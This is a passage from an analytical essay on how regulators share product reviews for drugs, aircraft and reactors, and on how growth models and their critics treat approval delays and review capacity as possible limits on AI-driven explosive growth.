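Most of the time saved came from companies applying sooner. Under Access, applications arrived 68 to 93 days after the FDA application, instead of 330 to 467 days. *Meeting report* describes an early Orbis case, the breast cancer drug Tukysa, whose maker applied to five regulators within 30 days. The United States approved it four months after the application, and the partner countries followed within another four months.

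Patients in those countries get the drug up to a year earlier, but this shortens a fixed delay and frees few reviewers. Some of the time saved may also reflect which drugs companies choose to submit, since a company is more likely to use a joint review for a product it already wants to launch everywhere. Skerritt and colleagues report that Access saves agencies resources, but they give no figure for staff hours and note that the first few joint reviews take extra effort.

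### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators rely on each other heavily for routine changes and less for new designs. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, each certify aircraft built in their own territory. The other agency then validates that decision and issues its own type certificate. For a simple change, the second agency accepts the first's findings without a technical review. For a new airliner, it examines points where the agencies' rules differ, unusual technology, and features that have caused safety problems before.

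EASA validated the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it, so the FAA's failure to understand the flight-control software affected Europe too. After the two crashes, while Congress was limiting what the FAA could delegate to Boeing, EASA reduced its reliance on the FAA by reviewing the design separately and flying its own tests in September 2020. It cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with some different conditions, such as allowing European crews to pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning that shakes the control column. EASA also got Boeing to commit to adding another source of data on the angle of the wings to the airflow, the measurement that had gone wrong in both crashes.

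Reactor regulators have pooled less capacity. The NRC and its Canadian counterpart agreed in 2019 to cooperate on small reactors, and the UK's nuclear regulator joined them in March 2024. One of their main subjects is the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. American and Canadian staff have jointly reviewed selected topics, such as the method for calculating conditions inside the containment building.

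The three countries are, however, making different kinds of decision. Canada licensed construction of the first unit, at Darlington in Ontario, in April 2025. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied the next month for a permit to build one at Clinch River, and the NRC aimed to finish that review by December 2026. In the UK, the company asked for only the first two steps of a three-step design assessment, which stop short of full acceptance. The agencies can share analysis, but the NRC cannot simply recognise the Canadian licence, because it is for a site in Ontario and is not a design certificate. The US and UK governments promised in September 2025 to make more use of each other's reactor assessments.

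### The most that pooling can add

Suppose eight regulators each have enough staff for 100 full reviews a year, and every product goes to all eight. Together they carry out 800 reviews but approve at most 100 different products. If all eight accepted a single review of each product, the same staff could review 800 products.

An eightfold gain in capacity would cover three doublings of applications, which would take about 43 years if applications grew 5% a year, eight years at 30%, and three years if they doubled every year. After that, approvals would again grow only as fast as the regulators' combined capacity, as they would after any one-time gain.

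Real schemes fall short of this because relying regulators repeat part of the work. If each of the other seven does a share *r* of a full review, the work per product falls from 8 reviews to 1 + 7*r*, and

Gain in capacity = 8/(1 + 7r)

| Share of the review repeated (r) | Gain, eight regulators | How long it lasts if applications double every year | Gain, 50 regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 times | 3 years | 50 times |
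| 10% | 4.7 times | 2.2 years | 8.5 times |
| 25% | 2.9 times | 1.5 years | 3.8 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 10 months | 2.0 times |

If each country repeats a share *r* of the work, the gain from pooling stays below 1/*r* however many countries join, so repeating a tenth of the work keeps it below tenfold. Even if all of the world's roughly 200 countries did full reviews today, pooling with no repeated work would cover fewer than eight doublings.

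Most products go to far fewer regulators than that. The median Orbis application involved three countries, according to FDA slides, so the gain is at most threefold. Countries such as New Zealand already rely on others for many of their approvals, so part of that gain has already been made.

### Why regulators repeat some of the work

Some repetition reflects real differences between countries. Companies often sell different versions of a medicine in different countries, and the Ministry of Health wanted to exclude vaccines from New Zealand's fast route if their value depends on which diseases are common locally. Standards of evidence also differ, and some Access members ask for so much manufacturing data that companies leave them out of a joint application or avoid the consortium altogether. Regulators could reduce this problem by agreeing on common requirements, as aviation regulators have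 largely done, but they would have to do so before a surge to benefit much.

Under IMDRF's definition, a regulator that relies on another also remains accountable for its own decision. If a product recognised on the basis of an FDA approval injures people in the UK, ministers cannot refer the victims to the FDA. The MHRA therefore keeps the power to reject applications that another regulator has approved. If it rarely uses this power, the work need not take many hours, but any agency that expects to answer for a decision will want to review at least some of the application first.

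### When everyone waits for the same regulator

The eightfold gain depends on the regulators reviewing different products. If seven of them wait for the FDA to approve everything first, they would save money, but the number of new products could not exceed what the FDA can review, however many idle reviewers the others have.

Orbis has some of this weakness. The FDA has to coordinate the partners on top of doing its own review, and it says it cannot currently add more countries. FDA's *Project Orbis* lists eight partners. The UK accepts decisions from a wider group of regulators, but companies still rely mostly on the EU's. Wang and colleagues found 14 new active substances on the 110-day route, 11 of which relied on an EU decision. Applications based on EU approvals also tend to be quicker, according to an MHRA official quoted in Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*.

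A country that relies on another's overloaded approval system also takes on its delays. The UK plans to introduce indefinite recognition of the EU's approval mark for medical devices by April 2027, subject to consultation, according to the UK government's *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) economic growth goals*. This would save British reviewers a lot of work, but manufacturers who used this route would still have to wait for the EU's notified bodies.

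Dividing the work, as Access does, avoids a single lead regulator. But every member has to keep enough specialists to do its share, and a government that can get approvals from abroad may prefer to cut its own review staff. If all the relying countries did so, the capacity freed by pooling would disappear. New Zealand's health ministry had a related worry, that other regulators would stop sharing data with a country they saw as a free rider.

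### Shared mistakes

The 737 MAX shows how one regulator's mistake can spread, but separate reviews protect people less than one might expect. Suppose each regulator misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If eight countries review products separately, each still approves a tenth of the flawed ones on average, the same as if all eight accepted one shared review of equal quality. Separate reviews do have an advantage, because one country's refusal can warn the others. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would both miss only one flaw in a hundred.

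Different regulators' reviews are unlikely to be fully independent, because regulators read the same company's data and often use similar methods. Reviewers could easily fail on the same cases, as the separately written programs did in the software experiment. A second reviewer helps most by looking at different evidence, as EASA did when it flew its own tests.

New Zealand's requirement for two overseas approvals keeps some of this protection. Skerritt and colleagues object that waiting for the second approval will make the route slower. The UK requires only one approval, but it must come from a full, independent review. This prevents a chain of countries from all relying on one assessment that nobody else has checked.

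Regulators could also use part of the gain for a second review. If two of the eight fully reviewed each product and the other six accepted the result, capacity would still rise fourfold, enough for two doublings of applications instead of three. If applications doubled every year, the added capacity would run out one year sooner. That seems reasonable for a flight-control system or a reactor, but a single review is probably enough for the tenth generic version of an old drug.

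## How growth models and their critics treat regulation

Delegated reviews, better software and shared approvals all help a regulator that already wants to approve more products, but most writers on explosive growth start by asking whether governments will let AI do the work at all. Regulation can take different forms, and an argument that works against one can fail against another. Some of these writers treat regulation as a ban and some as a delay. Their critics worry more about slow tasks that the rest of the economy cannot do without, and approval could be one of these.

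In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argued that AI could restart a feedback loop that ran for most of history, in which more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. If AI could replace human labour, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Approval affects the step from ideas to output, because a new product adds nothing to output until a company is allowed to sell it.

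### Regulation as a ban

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, the first of which is regulation. They consider rules on training and using AI, not the approval of products that AI helps design. A government could restrict very large training runs, ban unsupervised AI from courtrooms and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to keep data from developers.

They take the objection seriously. Training a leading model takes so much computing equipment that a government could probably police it, at least for some years, and a visible disaster might frighten governments into acting. Governments can also move quickly. Binder mentions that the United States put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

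But Erdil and Besiroglu expect such limits to weaken with time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In computer vision, the computing needed halves every 9 months by one estimate and every 16 months by another. After ten years at those rates, the same performance would take between 1/180 and 1/10,000 as much computing. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller projects, and would eventually need surveillance on a scale no government has attempted.

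Breaking the rules would also bring enormous rewards, since AI that could do most human work might raise output by several orders of magnitude and bring a decisive military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think nuclear arms control is a better comparison than the regulation of nuclear energy. Countries cooperate on arms control, but imperfectly, and it has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading.

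They also cite England's attempt to keep the technologies of the Industrial Revolution to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. The two authors judge it "unlikely" that regulation of AI training and use will block explosive growth. To block it, the rules would have to hold growth near its historical rate for several decades.

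This is a fairly strong argument about bans on AI, but much of it does not apply to product approval. Software may become cheap enough to hide, while a reactor or an airliner will stay large, expensive and easy to trace to its manufacturer. Nuclear energy is a closer comparison for approvals, and regulators have made reactor builders wait for decades. England's failure to keep machines from foreigners who wanted them is weak evidence about whether a government can make its own manufacturers wait.

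### Competition between countries

Binder expects regulation to slow the use of robots but doubts that anyone could prevent their use altogether. If one US state forbade them, companies would build in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to abstain, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and they would always be tempted to use it themselves.

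The argument holds even if only one country is willing and it starts small. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* includes a simple model in which investors put a share of national output into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of output, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the permitted investment 130-fold delays this doubling by about seven years but doesn't change the eventual growth rate.

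However, while the automated sector in this model is small, it can buy whatever it needs from the rest of the economy. A small country that welcomed robots would have to import chips and machine tools, and stricter countries might refuse to sell them.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder also gives an example of how quickly a cautious country could fall behind. Two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second.

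An approval that every new plant has to wait for would have a similar effect. In the rough extension of Binder's model used earlier, growth is 0.60 a year when structures have a one-year lag and 0.31 when they have a five-year lag. A country with the five-year lag would have half the output of a rival with the one-year lag after less than two and a half years, and about an eighteenth after ten.

Even a one-time delay could be hard to accept in such a race. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Yet in the same essay he calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", because nobody knows whether suitable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. These claims are compatible because a delay shared by every country is small compared with the uncertainty about when explosive growth will begin, while a delay in one country changes which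 country is more powerful.

Competition could lead governments to speed up or narrow approval rather than abandon it. A government that feared falling behind could hire more reviewers, accept other countries' approvals, or exempt factories while keeping its rules for medicines. It would have less reason to hurry a new drug than a new machine tool, because a rival with better drugs is less of a military threat than one with better machine tools.

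There is also some evidence that large gains do not always persuade countries to remove obstacles. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report (not the Charles Jones who modelled ideas as recipes), points out that most people live in countries that have not managed to use existing technologies. They consume 5 to 20 times less than people in the richest countries, and in some places 100 times less. He thinks governance often obstructs growth.

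This does not refute Binder, because some of those countries may lack the means to use the technologies, and his argument needs only one country to go ahead. But it weakens the idea that others would quickly copy a successful one. The type of government may matter too. Forethought's interview *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth.

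### Regulation as a delay

Binder's construction lags do not include the time needed for approval. His example of fast building is Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build, not counting any wait for permission before work began.

Binder's data presumably already include some of today's waiting. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* explains that an industry whose factories take two years to build appears in the statistics to need more capital, because investors' money is tied up in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of capital. But Binder finds that an economy with a two-year lag on structures grows at 0.49 a year, and at that rate the same wait multiplies the capital tied up in structures by about 2.7. Statistics from a slow-growing economy therefore understate how much waiting matters in a fast-growing one.

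In his fastest scenario, Binder removes regulatory time and assumes that robot crews can match the quickest building times anyone has demonstrated. He also leaves out the multi-year order backlogs for aircraft and transformers, because they reflect how many orders are waiting, not how long the product takes to make. These choices make sense for estimating the highest physically possible growth rate. But they exclude both effects of approval, because a permit is regulatory time and a regulator's backlog is a queue of the kind he sets aside. Manufacturers should work through their order backlogs as they expand, but a regulator's backlog shrinks only if the regulator's capacity catches up with applications.

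Forethought's claim that output would double roughly every year even under "heavy regulation" depends on the kind of regulation. In the rough extension of Binder's model, output doubles that fast only if the lag for structures is under about five months, and ordinary construction already takes that long. Binder himself gets a doubling time of 1.2 years, assuming lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment, with an allowance for costlier mining.

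So the claim could hold for a one-time approval or for rules that only make production a little more expensive, but not if every new plant has to wait a year for a permit.

A recurring wait slows growth even more at the start, when the economy has few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* calculates how long today's US economy would take to first double its energy output after full automation if half of all output went into investment.

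| Lag before new capital can operate | First doubling of energy output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | 5.8 years |

Over the range Binder tested, each additional year of lag delays the first doubling by about three years. If that pattern continued, a five-year lag would postpone the first doubling to about year 18, though that is a long way to extrapolate.

Binder thinks the timeline could stretch much beyond seven years only with "very long construction lags or very low savings rates". He treats neither as likely, but requiring a licence for every power plant could easily cause a very long lag. That would hold back energy, which is already the slowest to expand of the sectors that growth depends on because power generation needs so much capital.

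These calculations establish that an automated economy could physically grow very fast, but not that it would. A commentator who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder objected that his analyses "say very little about its likelihood". Binder argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. But a prediction of slow growth could also rest on a claim about institutions, that the technology will work but the rules for using it will keep growth slow.

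### Slow tasks that everything else needs

Benjamin Jones thinks growth of 30% a year is very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks. As people get better at producing something, they spend a smaller share of their income on it, and what remains is mostly work that improves slowly, such as repairing windows or treating broken legs. In 2018, one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Progress like this made corn cheap, and agriculture fell from about half of US output to a couple of per cent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, while overall growth has, if anything, slowed.

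He had developed the argument formally with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, the model treats AI as the latest stage of automation. If AI automates research, growth can speed up or even become infinite. But if some essential tasks are hard to improve, an economy can automate almost everything and still grow slowly.

The result depends on how easily one task can stand in for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, people can largely make do with more of one thing and less of another. When σ is below 1 the tasks are poor substitutes, as with the engine and wings of an aircraft. Suppose a slow task accounts for a fifth of spending at first. Let F be the amount of all other tasks that the economy performs, and S the amount of the slow one, with both starting at 1. For σ = 0.5, output is

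Y = 1/(0.8/F + 0.2/S)

As F grows, 0.8/F shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 5 × S. From then on, output can grow only as fast as the slow task. In the table, F doubles every year and S grows 5% a year. (The last column uses σ = 2. The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Year | Fast tasks (F) | Slow task (S) | Output, poor substitutes | Growth over the past year | Output, good substitutes |
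|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 69% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.16 | 3.7 | 40% | 6.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.28 | 5.5 | 18% | 23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.63 | 8.1 | 5.6% | 668 |
| 20 | 1 million | 2.65 | 13 | 5.0% | 670,000 |

When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the economy grows explosively for three years and then slows to the pace of its slowest task, which economists call a weak link. An observer in year 3 might easily conclude that the bottleneck theory was wrong.

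In work with Tonetti, Charles Jones has since measured how much weak links mattered in the past. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but kept improving the machines used for tasks already automated, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output growth that additional labour and capital don't explain) between 1950 and 2023. In their account, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people, but most growth came from automating more tasks, because the remaining weak links soon limit the gains from better machines on the same tasks.

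The figure comes from a model, not an experiment, but it implies that rules letting companies improve their existing machines while keeping AI out of new tasks could remove most of the growth. A permanent ban would be like the 1950 freeze. Opening each new task to AI five years late would be a fixed delay, with only a level effect.

### How far workers can relieve a bottleneck

Binder replies that a few tasks AI cannot do would matter less than one might think, because the people AI displaces from other tasks could do them. If one task in twenty still needed humans, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects that someone would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

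Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point more generally. They suppose that AI supplies unlimited amounts of every task except a share *f*, and that all workers and equipment move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

f^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks AI cannot do | No substitution (σ = 0) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
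| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |

The top left figure is Binder's twenty-fold increase. The two economists consider σ = 1/2 plausible because estimates of how easily capital can replace labour range from 0.45 to 0.87. A hundred-fold increase would support growth of 30% a year for almost 18 years. At σ = 1/3 with a quarter of tasks left over, the increase is only eight-fold, and they concede that this could well prevent explosive growth.

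They also acknowledge weaknesses in the calculation. Nobody knows a realistic value for *f*. AI output is never unlimited, and they estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The increase might also take so long that annual growth never reached 30%.

This calculation describes product approval poorly, even though there would be enough people at first. A thousand times the FDA drug centre's 2005 staff would be only about 1.5% of the US labour force of 165 million. But a displaced accountant cannot assess a reactor without years of training, and extra workers cannot shorten a fatigue test that has to run for fourteen months. The calculation also assumes that resources flow to the bottleneck because work there pays well, whereas a legislature decides whether a public agency gets more resources.

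### When approval is the slow task

Approval is a weak link for a new airliner because the manufacturer cannot make up for a missing certificate with better engines or a second factory. But for the economy as a whole, approval becomes a weak link only if growth depends on a steady supply of new approvals and that supply grows slowly.

Davidson and Benjamin Jones disagree about whether growth would need new products. In his review, Jones calculates that growth of 30% a year would make people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years. He doubts that more of today's goods could achieve this. Self-driving cars would free people from driving, but a million extra cars would not get anyone across town faster and might add to the traffic. People would need a completely new way to travel, such as flying vehicles that go door to door or very fast underground trains.

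Inventing these would take experiments as well as theory. A machine that needed a larger particle collider to test its ideas would have to wait years for someone to build one. Jones does not discuss product approval here, but a new kind of aircraft or railway would need it, and regulators would probably have no established set of tests to use.

Davidson answered that output per person could rise 100-fold without much new infrastructure. Average world output was about $10,000 a person, while some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year. If AI raised everyone to that level of consumption over 18 years, output would grow about 30% a year. He also expected AI experts to provide large amounts of medical advice, teaching and business consulting.

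If Davidson is right, approval would seldom be the main constraint on growth, because people would consume more copies of existing products, and most kinds of advice do not need a regulator's approval. In Binder's economy, which mostly makes metals, machinery and factories, product approval would matter mainly for power plants and other sites. If Jones is right that growth needs new kinds of products, approval matters much more. Davidson and Jones could also both be right at different times, if copying provides the first hundred-fold increase and new designs have to provide the next.

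Davidson accepted that regulation would keep AI from formally replacing doctors and lawyers in many places. He suggested that AI might still do most of the work while a qualified person gave "the legal stamp of approval". This would greatly relieve the bottleneck if the person only signed, but if they also had to check each case, the gain would be a one-off multiplier, as it is for AI tools inside agencies. He also expected places with looser rules to prosper and others to copy them.

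Benjamin Jones adds a reason to expect rules to tighten as growth speeds up. Pilots and the owners of aircraft and airports would lose a great deal if something better replaced air travel, so they would probably try to block it. Governments already struggle to protect displaced workers when growth is slow. Fast growth might therefore lengthen approval delays, and delays that keep lengthening reduce the growth rate itself. Jones does not estimate how strong this resistance would be, and it might take the form of subsidies or tariffs instead of slower approvals.

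A steady rate of approvals can also make growth accelerate when tasks are weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if AI takes over the same number of tasks each year, growth is slow at first and becomes extremely fast near the end, because the last tasks to be automated limit total output. Suppose regulators open 1% of today's tasks to AI every year, AI output in those tasks is unlimited, and σ is 0.5. Output grows 2% in the first year, about 4% in the fifty-first, and more than 30% for the first time in the ninety-third.

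In this example, a capacity limit does not prevent explosive growth, but ninety-two years of slower growth would be much the same as a permanent limit for anyone alive at the start. The example also differs from that of the regulator with a constant number of product approvals, because the queue of tasks to automate eventually empties, while new products can keep arriving forever.

### Review capacity is missing from the models

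None of these growth models has a variable for the number of applications a regulator can decide in a year. Proponents model investment delays, construction lags and the cost of robots. Critics model tasks that improve slowly, which could include approval, but they do not model a queue of applications or the staff who process them.

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, comes closest to making a capacity argument. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators. The phrase comes from computing, where attackers flood a website with so many requests that it cannot serve anyone else. People with AI tools could do the same to an agency by filing enormous numbers of applications, complaints or lawsuits. The e-cigarette applications of 2020 had a similar effect, though the companies were seeking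 approval rather than trying to cause disruption.

Review capacity is easy to overlook in Binder's data because input-output tables record what industries buy from one another. The FAA does not charge for a type certificate, so apart from what a manufacturer spends while waiting, its purchases would look the same whether the certificate took one year or ten.

Models of full automation also do not specify who reviews projects. If AI can do every task, it can presumably assess a reactor design, so review capacity could grow as fast as the economy. But assuming that AI can do this work does not establish that the law would let it make the decision. If the law required humans to decide, the models would need a separate growth rate for human reviewers.

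That rate could be above or below the threshold for explosive growth. In the earlier example of reviewers training recruits, it was about 41% a year if nobody left and 27% if a tenth of the staff left each year. The faster rate could not continue indefinitely, because an agency that started at the size the FDA's drug centre was in 2005 would employ 1% of the US labour force after about 19 years.
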